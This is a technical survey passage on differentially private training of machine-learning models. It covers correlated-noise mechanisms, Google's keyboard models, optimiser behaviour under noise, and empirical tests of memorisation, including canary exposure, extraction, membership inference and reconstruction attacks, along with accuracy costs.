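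DP-SGD sets **C** to the identity matrix. At the other extreme, **B** is the identity and the algorithm adds noise directly to each running sum. Both choices give an error of σ√T. A computer can search for the best factorisation, whose error is between σ ln(2T + 1)/π and σ(1 + ln(T)/π).

| Noise pattern | Worst error over 10,000 steps, in units of σC |
|---|---|
| Independent noise (DP-SGD) | 100 |
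| Tree aggregation | 13.5 |
| Taking back 99% of the last draw | 10 |
| Best factorisation | between 3.2 and 3.9 |

The best factorisation takes a lot of time or memory to run, because each step may combine the noise from every earlier step. The code can regenerate old noise from a random seed instead of storing it, but a single update near the end of this run would then require nearly 10,000 noise vectors, each with one entry per weight. With a *banded* matrix **C**, in which only the diagonal and the b − 1 diagonals just below it are non-zero, each step stores and combines only about b noise vectors. For a model with a billion weights stored in four bytes each, 32 bands would take about 128 GB. A *buffered linear Toeplitz* (BLT) matrix instead summarises the past noise in a few buffers that decay at different rates. Pillutla and colleagues found no benefit from more than five buffers, so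 the same model would need about 20 GB. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via $b$-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) notes that banded matrices with a constant value along each diagonal lose little utility compared with more general ones.

Bands also make amplification by subsampling possible again. The usual proof requires each step's noise to be independent, so it doesn't apply to correlated noise. But with b bands, a gradient affects only b consecutive rows of **CG**. The developer can split the data into b blocks and rotate through them, drawing each batch from a single block by Poisson subsampling. By the time a record's block comes up again, its earlier gradient no longer affects current or later rows. The privacy guarantee is then the same as for DP-SGD with T/b steps and a sampling rate of bq.

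For the earlier example run (q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps), ten bands give the same privacy as 1,000 steps at q = 0.1, which raises μ from 0.25 to about 0.8. With 100 bands, each block is a single batch, so there is no amplification and μ is 2.5. Using more bands cancels more noise but reduces amplification, so the best number depends on the privacy target. When Pillutla and colleagues optimised the number of bands for a run of 2,048 steps, they needed fewer at ε = 1 than at ε = 10, where sampling gave almost no amplification.

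### When correlated noise beats DP-SGD

Correlated noise helps most when training passes over the data once. If each record is used k times, at least b steps apart, a banded pattern needs √k times as much noise as a single use would. If every record is in every batch, correlation offers no improvement. Correlated noise also does relatively well when random sampling is impossible, or when ε is large enough that sampling adds little protection. At small ε, DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling can beat correlated noise without amplification. Banded noise can be used in both cases, since with one band it is DP-SGD, but in 2025 Pillutla and colleagues knew of no major training platform that supported the rotating sampling scheme.

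Lower error in the running sums doesn't guarantee a better model, and no general theory predicts one from the other. Linear regression is an exception. The excess error from independent noise grows with the number of weights, while the excess error from suitably correlated noise grows with the *effective dimension*, which is much smaller when the inputs vary mainly in a few directions. In those directions, later gradients push the weights back after noise has moved them. In other directions, the gradients are too weak to do so, and independent noise accumulates unless the algorithm cancels it. This analysis compares the effects of the noise but leaves out clipping, so the algorithm it studies is not actually private.

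### Treating one user as one record

DP-FedAvg, which McMahan, Ramage, Talwar and Zhang published in 2018, provides user-level privacy in federated learning. Each selected phone takes several gradient steps on its own data. The algorithm treats the total change in each phone's weights as a single vector, clips it to length C, and adds noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of the clipped vectors. This limits how far each user can move the model, whether they have ten messages or 10,000. A server can also apply this method without phones by averaging the gradients of all of one user's examples and clipping the average.

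A user-level guarantee is stronger but harder to achieve, because N is now the number of users. If 10,000 people wrote a million messages, N falls from a million to 10,000. With the same noise multiplier, number of steps and number of records per batch, the approximation μ ≈ B√T/(Nσ) gives a value 100 times larger. A user's combined update carries more information than the gradient of one message, which partly offsets this. Repeated participation also weakens the user's guarantee, even if the phone trains on new messages each time. Pillutla and colleagues point to later work that keeps per-example clipping and computes a tighter user-level guarantee than group privacy gives.

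### Google's keyboard models

The best-known use of these methods is in Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, whose language models correct typing errors and suggest the next word. Google trained these models with DP-FTRL on users' phones, and has since moved the training to a new system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The guarantee covers each device, so someone who types on two phones counts as two records.

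In the older system, phones computed their own updates and could contribute once in a set period, such as six days. The server could use only the phones that were available at the time. During 38 days of training for a Japanese model, 35.5 million devices were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Devices that were often available were more likely to contribute. In the new system, each phone uploads encrypted training data once. Only published programs running in trusted execution environments, the protected processors described in the previous section, can decrypt it. Google collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days and used all of them.

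With all the data available beforehand, the algorithm can space out each device's appearances as far as possible, which improves the privacy guarantee for a given amount of correlated noise. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the older system used a device up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between uses. The new one used each device at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The noise multiplier required for the same privacy guarantee fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

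Daly and colleagues report privacy as *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, in which a single number ρ limits the Rényi divergence at every order α to at most ρα. The production English model had ρ = 0.641 after adjustment to the same mechanism, and the new one has ρ = 0.215. Because these runs use Gaussian noise without amplification, ρ converts directly to μ through ρ = μ²/2.

| English Gboard model | ρ | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
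|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier production model | 0.641 | 1.13 | 7.5 | 2.5% |
| New system | 0.215 | 0.66 | 4.1 | 0.75% |

Daly and colleagues emphasise a threefold reduction in ρ, which corresponds to reducing μ by a factor of about 1.7. This is still a real gain, because the new model took three weeks to train instead of two months and worked as well for users. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the rate at which people changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same.

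So far, the new system has trained only models of up to 10 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models may need protected GPUs. The operator can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so the privacy analysis can't rely on amplification by subsampling. Hiding this selection from the operator would lower the provable privacy loss without changing the noise.

### Why noise interferes with Adam

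Adam, the most widely used optimiser for large models, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of the gradient, and v, of the gradient squared. It moves the weight by an amount proportional to m/√v, so weights with small but steady gradients still make progress. Privacy noise averages out to zero in m, but its square is always positive, so it raises every v by about

$$\Phi=\left(\frac{\sigma C}{B}\right)^2 .$$

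With σ = C = 1 and a batch of 256, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.0039. Without noise, Adam would move a weight with a steady gradient of 0.01 and another with 0.0001 equally fast. With noise, the first moves on average at 93% of that speed and the second at less than 3%. If noise dominates v for every weight, Adam divides all the updates by nearly the same number and behaves like ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

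DP-AdamBC, from Tang and colleagues, subtracts the expected excess and replaces the divisor with

$$\sqrt{\max(v-\Phi,\;\gamma')},$$

where γ′ is a small floor that prevents division by zero. Since Φ depends only on public settings, the correction uses no privacy budget. It works on average, but v itself fluctuates. With Adam's usual averaging, the random error in v is about 3% of Φ. For the weight with a gradient of 0.0001, that error is nearly 50 times the squared gradient that the subtraction is supposed to uncover, so its step size depends mostly on chance and on the floor.

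*DP-MacAdam* compares these optimisers with its own method, which combines Adam's update with AdaClip's per-coordinate clipping. The figures below are test accuracies for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for five passes over the data, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Method | ε = 10.4 | ε = 2.45 | ε = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 43.8% | 43.7% | 43.6% |
| DP-Adam | 58.9% | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| DP-AdamBC | 58.3% | 53.0% | 43.4% |
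| DP-MacAdam | 59.4% | 55.6% | 48.5% |

DP-MacAdam leads DP-SGD by 12 points at ε = 2.45, but DP-SGD's accuracy hardly changes as ε falls from 10.4 to 0.66, so something other than noise is evidently limiting it. Each method ran at one fixed learning rate, and DP-SGD probably needed a higher one or a longer run. The fixed rate may also have lowered DP-AdamBC's accuracy, since its correction changes the size of every step. DP-MacAdam leads DP-Adam by about one point at ε = 2.45 and trails it at ε = 0.66. On MNIST digits at ε = 1.46, DP-MacAdam reached 92.4%, DP-Adam 91.9% and DP-SGD 88.7%.

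### What remains after tuning

In *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the advantage of adaptive methods comes from tuning. Their theory uses DP-SignSGD, a simpler relative of Adam that keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the noisy gradient. If the developer tunes the learning rate at one ε and then tightens privacy without retuning, the loss caused by privacy noise grows as 1/ε² for DP-SGD but only as 1/ε for DP-SignSGD. With the best learning rate at every ε, the two reach about the same loss. DP-SGD's best rate shrinks in proportion to ε, while DP-SignSGD's barely changes.

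Their experiments with simple text classifiers, trained on IMDB film reviews and Stack Overflow posts, showed the same pattern for DP-Adam. On IMDB, ε ranged from 3.39 down to 0.45, and DP-SGD with fixed settings diverged when ε was too small. They also cite earlier work on fine-tuning language models in which the gap between DP-Adam and DP-SGD essentially disappeared after careful tuning. Adaptive methods still have the advantage of needing less retuning.

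Filtering methods try to reduce noise by combining noisy gradients from successive steps. Unlike correlated-noise methods, they work after the noise has been added, so they need no new privacy proof. A plain moving average suppresses noise but lags behind when the true gradient changes. DiSK reduces this lag by also measuring each example's gradient at a point slightly further along the current path, which requires a second gradient calculation. *FIBER* (Dm, Do and colleagues, 2026) keeps that measurement but smooths the difference between each new gradient and the current estimate, which lets the estimate follow a steady drift.

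Filtering also changes the correction that Adam needs. At FIBER's default setting, 85% of the noise variance remains after filtering, so FIBER subtracts 0.85Φ, because subtracting all of Φ would remove too much. The filter can remove at most half of the variance. Dm and colleagues gave every optimiser 100 trials for each task and privacy budget, which is much fairer than comparing them at one fixed learning rate. Across image classification, language understanding and text generation, they report the clearest gains at small ε and in long runs. At larger ε, FIBER was only competitive.

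Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the momentum for each weight matrix as a set of directions with different strengths and makes all the strengths equal before taking a step, so rescaling the whole matrix doesn't change the step. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues prove in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) that clipping mostly rescales the expected gradient, so Muon is affected only by the smaller part of the clipping bias that changes the gradient's direction. But equalising the strengths can also amplify weak directions that contain almost nothing but noise. Their full convergence theorem requires the noise to be small compared with the clipping norm, and none of their DP-Muon runs met this condition.

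Gaponov and colleagues varied the learning rate, momentum and batch size for each optimiser. On CIFAR-10, DP-Muon had the lowest average test loss at all but one batch size, though at intermediate sizes its lead was within the variation between runs. Without privacy, Muon did best at every batch size. For a private language model with 30 million weights, DP-Muon did best only with small batches. Private training works best with batches ten to a hundred times larger than usual, and DP-Adam did better than DP-Muon near the best batch size for private training.

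## How much less privately trained models memorise

The optimiser and noise pattern affect how well a private model learns, but ε and δ still only limit what the best possible attack could achieve. At ε = 8, a common choice in practice, that limit rules out very little, so confidence in the model has to come largely from attacking it and seeing what leaks. Attacks usually recover far less than the limit allows, and researchers disagree about how reassuring that is.

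### Planted secrets

The oldest tests use canaries. Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added one sentence containing nine random digits to a standard collection of English text, and trained a network of about 600,000 weights to predict the text character by character. They then ranked the planted number among all the billion possible nine-digit numbers, according to how probable the network made each one, and computed its *exposure*:

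$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(10^9)-\log_2(\text{rank}).$$

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The maximum is about 30, when the planted number, or canary, ranks first. Jagielski (2023) points out in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that exposure is about 1 when a model has memorised nothing, because the canary ranks near the middle on average. Exposure also indicates how easily an attacker could infer that the canary was in the training data. A canary with an exposure of 10 ranks in the top thousandth, so an attacker who flags only that fraction of candidates would include it.

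The team trained private models at a wide range of ε, mostly with RMSProp, an optimiser related to Adam. Lower test loss means better predictions.

| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, RMSProp | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| Private, RMSProp | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Private, RMSProp | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private, RMSProp | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private, RMSProp | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.32 | 3.2 |
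| Private, RMSProp | 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary gradient descent | none | 1.86 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary RMSProp | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |

Extraction recovered the number only from the ordinary RMSProp model. A canary that the model has not memorised at all would reach an exposure of 3.2 about one time in nine, so the private results are close to chance. Weaker learning doesn't fully explain the private models' low exposure, because the model trained by ordinary gradient descent predicted text worse than all six private models in the table, yet its canary was far more exposed.

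Theory accounts for the first three rows. If the canary is not in the training data, a random nine-digit number has a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking first. At ε = 5.26, training on the canary can multiply that chance by at most 192, to about two in ten million. At ε = 89, the multiplier is larger than a billion, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The low exposure in the last three private rows is only an experimental finding, based on one canary in one small network per setting.

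### Personal details after fine-tuning

Real secrets are messier than random digits because they occur in several places and the surrounding text often gives hints. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European human rights cases, emails from the company Enron, and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with private fine-tuning at ε = 8, and excluded details that the public model could already produce before fine-tuning.

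The extraction attack sampled about four million tokens from the model without a prompt and counted how many of the personal details in the training data appeared. The reconstruction attack removed a name from a training sentence, had the model propose 64 replacements and kept the one that made the sentence most probable. In the easiest attack, the attacker had a list of 100 candidates that included the right one. The table shows success rates for GPT-2 Large, first trained without differential privacy and then with it at ε = 8.

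| Attack | Court cases | Enron emails | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 23% → 3.0% | 7.2% → 2.3% | 13.6% → 6.5% |
| Reconstructing a missing name | 18.3% → 0.6% | 12.7% → 0.6% | 1.7% → 0.4% |
| Choosing from 100 candidates | 70% → 8.3% | 50.5% → 3.8% | 28.3% → 4.3% |

Private training helped in every case, but on the Yelp reviews it only halved extraction. An attacker guessing among 100 candidates would be right 1% of the time, so a success rate of 8.3% is a real leak. But when Lukas and colleagues attacked a model trained on scrubbed data at the same ε, their test for whether a sentence had been in the training data did no better than guessing.

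Repetition probably explains part of the difference. In ordinary models, details that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often, and some that occurred only once also leaked. The researchers never saw a private model leak a detail that occurred only once, which fits the fact that differential privacy protects a single record more strongly than a group of records. Hints in the text also matter. The private Enron model leaked no real phone numbers, but it leaked email addresses, which usually resemble their owners' names.

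Memorisation remains a problem in larger models. Without differential privacy, extraction from the court cases rose from 9% with the smallest GPT-2 to 23% with the large one, while at ε = 8 it stayed near 3% for every size. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) finds that ordinary fine-tuning also increases leakage in the newer Qwen, Llama and Gemini models, and that the increase generally grows with model size.

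### What a million clean samples can rule out

Google ran the largest extraction test of a private model on *VaultGemma*, its billion-parameter language model with ε ≤ 2 per sequence. The developers took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted a continuation as approximately memorised if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. VaultGemma produced no exact or approximate matches. Every non-private Gemma model produced some, although the rate fell from one generation to the next as Google changed its training methods. VaultGemma used the older methods of Gemma 2, so those changes can't explain its result.

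Finding no matches in a million random samples rules out, with 95% confidence, a true rate above about three in a million. The training data filled roughly 13 billion sequences, so the model could still have memorised about 38,000 of them. The developers spread their samples across many collections of text, so the limit is weaker for any one collection. If one supplied 10,000 samples, its rate could be as high as three in 10,000. The test also covers only one kind of attack. A model that fails to continue a passage word for word might still complete a phone number within it, or reveal through its probabilities that the passage was in the training data.

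For text that appears in only one sequence, the guarantee is much stronger than the test. If a model trained without the passage had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the right continuation, VaultGemma's chance would be below one in 100 million. The test is more useful for checking repeated text, which the guarantee for one sequence protects poorly, and for finding serious bugs. Some of the difference between VaultGemma and the other Gemma models may also arise because VaultGemma is weaker, and so worse at guessing predictable text.

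### Membership inference with a likelihood ratio

Extraction tests miss models that have retained a trace of a record but don't reproduce it. Membership inference can detect such traces, and the standard method is the *likelihood ratio attack* (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues published in 2022. To find out whether a photo was in the target model's training data, the attacker trains many *shadow models* on similar data, about half of them with the photo and half without. Each shadow model gives the photo a score based on its confidence in the correct label. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the photo and another to the scores from models that didn't. The attacker then calculates how probable the target model's score is under each curve, and answers "member" if the ratio of the first probability to the second passes a threshold.

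The method compares each photo with itself because some photos are hard to classify whether or not the model has seen them. If the two curves have the same width and their centres are d standard deviations apart, the attack's success rate follows the formula for Gaussian differential privacy, with d in place of μ. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identifies 1.8% of members when the gap is one standard deviation and 82% when it is four.

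Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, used LiRA on image classifiers. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on public images, using only 10 photos per class from CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. One version trained only the final layer, or head. Another also trained FiLM adapters, which rescale and shift values inside the network. For each setting they trained 257 models and attacked each one using the other 256 as shadow models.

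The table gives the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The cap is the theoretical limit for any attack, and it includes the experiment's δ of 1/1000.

| ε | Head only | FiLM adapters | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.37% |
| 2 | 0.36% | 0.30% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 0.65% | 0.56% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 99.97% |
| No privacy | 82.2% | 52.5% | none |

At ε = 2, the attack reached more than a third of the cap. At ε = 8, it identified at most 1.5% of members, although the cap allowed for nearly all of them.

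If half of all candidates are members, the attack at ε = 2 with FiLM adapters flags three members for every non-member it flags by mistake. With a looser threshold, which allowed a 10% false positive rate, the attack found 36–38% of members at ε = 8, compared with 93–97% without privacy. Much of the protection came from the model learning less, since in a similar experiment with 1,000 CIFAR-100 photos, accuracy when only the head was trained fell from 62% without privacy to 11% at ε = 2.

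### How the number of examples affects exposure

In models trained without differential privacy, having more examples per class made each photo harder to identify as training data. When only the head was trained, the attack's success at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 82% with 10 photos per class to 24% with 100. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* using a simplified classifier, which averages the S training examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average it matches best.

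One example makes up 1/S of its class average, so including it shifts the classifier's score for that example by an amount proportional to 1/S. The attacker doesn't know the other examples, and their random selection makes the score vary with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√S. The gap d is the shift divided by this standard deviation, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√S. When the gap is small, the attack's advantage over guessing is proportional to it, which gives a power law:

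$$\log(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\approx-\tfrac12\log S+\text{constant}.$$

Quadrupling the number of examples therefore halves the advantage. Experiments with real fine-tuned classifiers gave slopes close to −½, especially at higher false positive rates. The fitted formula also worked for a different pretrained network and for FiLM adapters. It underestimated the leakage from networks trained from scratch, which have to learn everything from the sensitive data.

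The risk to the most exposed records falls more slowly as the training set grows. An example far from the centre of its class starts with a larger gap, and a gap ten times as large takes a hundred times as many examples to shrink to the same size. While the gap is still several standard deviations wide, extra examples do little to protect the record. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, shrinking the gap from eight standard deviations to four takes four times the data and still leaves the attacker an 82% chance of identifying the record.

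On Patch Camelyon, a set of tissue images in two classes, the advantage against the single most exposed image had a slope of only −0.27, so four times the data reduced it by less than a third. Part of this may be an artefact, because each image's rate comes from only about 128 models trained on it, and chance inflates the highest of many thousands of noisy estimates.

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues also calculated how many examples per class an ordinary model would need before the attack's success fell to the cap for ε = 1, at a false positive rate of 10%. They got 160 for the average record and about seven million for the most exposed one, though the second figure extrapolates far beyond their data. Collecting more data thus protects typical members of large classes fairly well, but does little for an unusual record or a class that will always be small. An ordinary model that meets the cap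 against this attack also has no guarantee against a better one, such as an attack by someone who knows some of the other training records.

### Reconstructing a record

An attacker who knows every training record except one can sometimes calculate the missing one exactly. In logistic regression, for example, training stops where the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so the attacker can add up the known gradients and reverse the sign to get the missing record's gradient. Its gradient for the weights is the record's features multiplied by the prediction error, and its gradient for the intercept is the error alone, so dividing the first by the second gives the features.

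*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) extended this kind of attack to neural networks. The attacker trains many networks on datasets that differ only in the last record, then trains another network to predict that record from the weights. The attack produced recognisable reconstructions from standard image classifiers. The paper also found that differential privacy could stop the attack at settings that barely reduced the classifier's usefulness.

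The definition of differential privacy explains why reconstruction is easier to prevent than membership inference. Suppose an attacker who has no access to a model trained on the record would guess its contents, to some required accuracy, with probability κ. Access to the model can raise the chance of success to at most

$$e^{\varepsilon}\kappa+\delta .$$

At ε = 8, the multiplier is 2,981. This limits an attacker's chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN to about 30%, which is poor protection, and a random nine-digit number to about three in a million. A detailed photo is even harder to guess, so even an ε of 20 may leave reconstruction very unlikely. But for a diagnosis with ten equally likely values, ε = 8 gives almost no protection. A large ε can therefore be a sensible way to keep scans and long documents from being reconstructed, if nobody would mind an attacker learning a simple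 fact about the person.

Ziller and colleagues (2024) reported in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* that private training, even with very large values of ε, could defeat reconstruction attacks on medical images with negligible loss of performance. But according to *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Hayes and colleagues showed in 2023 that a higher sampling rate or more steps makes reconstruction more successful even when extra noise keeps ε and δ the same.

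### Why a large epsilon often passes the test

One explanation is that real attackers are much weaker than the one in the proof, who sees every update and may choose all the other records. An attacker using LiRA sees only the finished model's outputs and doesn't know the rest of the training data, whose randomness helps hide the target record. Ordinary records also reveal less than the worst case, because a real photo's gradient changes direction and may shrink as the model learns.

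This doesn't mean the proof is loose, because Annamalai and De Cristofaro came much closer to the proven ε in their audits when they chose starting weights that exposed the canary. Models trained with a large ε pass most tests because the circumstances are favourable, and a developer who relies on a large ε assumes they will stay favourable.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue that most tests measure average privacy leakage and so miss the people who are most exposed. They imagine a system that reveals only whether one particular person is in the data. In a dataset of 50,000 people, an attack on this system would beat guessing by only 0.002 percentage points on average, although that person has no privacy. The problem is milder in real models. Using 20,000 ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, they found that an attack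 with a 0.1% false positive rate identified 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed image in 99.9% of the cases where that image was a member. The images most at risk had wrong labels or unusual content, such as a boat on land.

The same criticism applies to the 1.0–1.5% that Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues measured at ε = 8. It is an average over all the photos and doesn't show how well private training protected the most unusual one. Clipping should especially help such photos, since unusual examples tend to have large gradients, but we can't tell from the proof at ε = 8 how much it helps.

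Hu and colleagues also found that models with the same ε can memorise very different amounts. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on invented author profiles, using 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and adjusted the noise to reach the same ε each time. They asked the models which genre each author wrote in. Among the models that had learned the task well at ε = 8, some named the right genre more than 80% of the time, while others had memorised very little.

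The learning rate had the strongest effect on memorisation, although it isn't used to calculate ε. For an attacker who sees every update, it only rescales the updates, but it strongly affects how much training data the finished model can reproduce. More steps and larger batches also increased memorisation, so the usual advice for making private models more accurate tends to make them leak more. For the same total computation, larger batches with fewer steps leaked less.

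These results are weaker evidence against ε than they first appear. In the experiment with the widest spread, the researchers used paraphrasing to expand the data fourfold, so each author's genre appeared in several records. For a fact in four records, group privacy turns ε = 8 into ε = 32, and a guarantee that weak can't be expected to prevent memorisation. The study does show that two developers reporting the same ε may release models with very different risks for repeated facts. An audit based on model losses would not have revealed this difference, because its estimates of ε had almost no correlation with how much the models memorised.

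Both sides can be right, but about different kinds of secret. There is good evidence that a large ε protects long, unguessable content that occurs once, but much weaker evidence that it protects repeated facts, simple attributes or whether an unusual person's data was used in training. For those, a developer needs either a small ε with the right unit of privacy or tests aimed at the most exposed records, run on the exact model due for release.

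### Deduplication, scrubbing and other informal defences

Developers often try simpler measures first, such as deduplication, which removes repeated text. Leakage in Lukas and colleagues' ordinary models grew in proportion to repetition, so cutting ten copies of a detail to one should reduce its leakage about tenfold. Other researchers have found an even steeper effect in models trained from scratch. But in a translation model that Carlini and colleagues tested, even a single copy made a canary 1,000 times more likely than chance, and four copies made the model memorise it completely. Deduplication also misses paraphrases. It works best alongside private training, because it reduces the number of records that share a secret and so limits how much the privacy guarantee weakens for that group of records.

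Scrubbing removes names, addresses and similar details before training. In the court-case experiment, it reduced extraction and reconstruction to zero, and an attacker choosing among 100 candidates did no better than guessing. On these measures it beat private training at ε = 8. But a membership attack on whole sentences still scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.96 for the undefended model, because the rest of each sentence remained. Scrubbing also depends on software recognising every sensitive detail, and the software may miss unusual secrets. Combining scrubbing with private training lowered the membership score to about 0.5.

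Methods that prevent overfitting do little to stop a model memorising planted secrets. In *The Secret Sharer*, neither weight decay nor dropout, two standard techniques, noticeably reduced exposure. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 left the planted secret fully extractable. The model began memorising while it was still improving on new text, so stopping training before it overfitted would not have prevented memorisation either.

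Other defences target membership inference directly. Aerni and colleagues re-tested five that reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. One randomises the model's confidence scores, and another stops the training loss from falling too low. A third trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to match, for each record, the outputs of only the models that weren't trained on that record. The fourth trains the final model on synthetic images, and the fifth trains most of the network without labels. Earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage about tenfold, because they averaged over all records or used attacks that didn't suit the defence.

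The researchers instead planted 500 canaries resembling the most exposed images and adapted LiRA to each defence. None of the five defences protected the canaries effectively. DP-SGD, tuned to reach similar accuracy, leaked less than all five, even though its noise was too low for ε to give a meaningful guarantee. In 2024, exceeding 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without public data required settings with an ε above 100 million. These results support using clipping and a little noise as an informal defence when a meaningful ε would reduce accuracy too much. This approach provides no more proof of privacy than the five defences did, so a developer who uses it should present the result as a test against known attacks.

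## The overall cost in accuracy and computation

Private models are less accurate mainly because of the noise in their gradients, and the main remedy is to average that noise over more examples. The noise in each coordinate of a batch's mean gradient has standard deviation σC/B. C only sets the scale, so the effect on learning depends on σ/B, which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the *noise-batch ratio* in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. For *VaultGemma*, Google's billion-weight private language model, σ was about 0.61 and B about 518,000. Across all billion coordinates, the noise in one update was therefore about 0.04C long, while the mean gradient could be up to C long. With batches of 1,000 and the same σ, the noise would have been about 19C long.

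### Why larger batches help at the same ε

A larger batch raises the sampling rate, so keeping ε fixed requires a larger σ. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, tried two very different batch sizes at ε = 8. In both cases they trained only the final layer of the same pretrained network on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes.

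| | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size B | 1,024 | 262,144 |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Updates | about 169,000 | 4,000 |
| Passes over the data | about 136 | about 800 |
| σ/B | 0.00059 | 0.000035 |
| Accuracy | 79.9% | 81.3% |

The 17-fold fall in the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, overstates the benefit of the large batch. The large-batch run makes 42 times fewer updates, so each has to move the weights further, which magnifies its noise. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) compares k steps with one step that uses a batch k times as large, a learning rate k times as high and a noise multiplier √k times as large. The single step adds the same total noise as the k steps. Merging 42 steps into one would therefore cut σ/B by a factor of √42, or about 6.5, without reducing the run's total noise.

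The remaining factor of about 2.6 is a real gain, because privacy loss rises steeply when σ is low. The more precise formula for μ gives more than twice the value of the simple rule μ ≈ q√T/σ at σ = 0.6, but the two agree to within 1% at σ = 9.1.

Once σ is well above 1, larger batches stop helping, and the large-batch run had already reached that point. Only more data, a weaker privacy guarantee or fewer updates can reduce the noise further. Training for longer can make a private model less accurate, because the extra updates require more noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, De and colleagues found that accuracy at ε = 8 and a batch size of 4,096 peaked at about 2,500 updates.

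Since accuracy depends mostly on σ/B, developers can tune with little computation. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest searching for good settings with a small batch size and a small σ, then multiplying both by the same number for the final run. The trial runs have much weaker privacy than the final one, which is another reason to tune on public data.

### Image classifiers trained from scratch

Abadi and colleagues set the first benchmarks in 2016. On the MNIST handwritten digits, their private networks reached 90% accuracy at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On the harder CIFAR-10 dataset, they reached 67%, 70% and 73% at ε = 2, 4 and 8, compared with about 80% for the same approach without privacy. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they reused the early layers of a model trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photos that they treated as public.

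No network trained entirely from scratch passed 73% accuracy at ε = 8 until 2022. Many researchers had assumed that large networks were unsuitable because the length of the noise vector grows with the number of weights, so they used small networks or replaced the early layers with fixed, hand-designed filters. One such design reached 60.3% at ε = 1 and 69.3% at ε = 3. De and colleagues showed that a standard 40-layer network could do better than this at ε = 3 and above if they adapted its training to the noise. At ε = 8, their changes raised accuracy on held-out photos.

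| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting point, with batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Rescaled weights in each convolutional layer | 71.2% |
| 16 altered copies of each photo | 78.4% |
| Averaging the weights over recent updates | 79.7% |

The altered copies are crops and mirror images. Ordinary training usually uses one altered copy of a photo at a time, but doing this in private training reduced accuracy. De and colleagues averaged the gradients of all 16 copies of a photo, then clipped the average. Each photo still contributes a vector no longer than the clipping limit C, so the copies use no extra privacy budget, and the averaged gradient varies less between updates. With even larger batches and 32 copies, the network reached 81.4% accuracy on the official test. Without privacy, the same type of network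 exceeds 95%.

Progress since then has been slow at ε = 8. Klause and colleagues added another normalisation layer and got 82.5%, the highest from-scratch figure in the comparison by *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*. A sparse method from *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reached 72.8% at ε = 8, well below the 2022 results, although its 64.4% at ε = 1 is higher than theirs. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) reached 72.3% at ε = 1 by first training the network on images generated by random processes, which contain no personal data.

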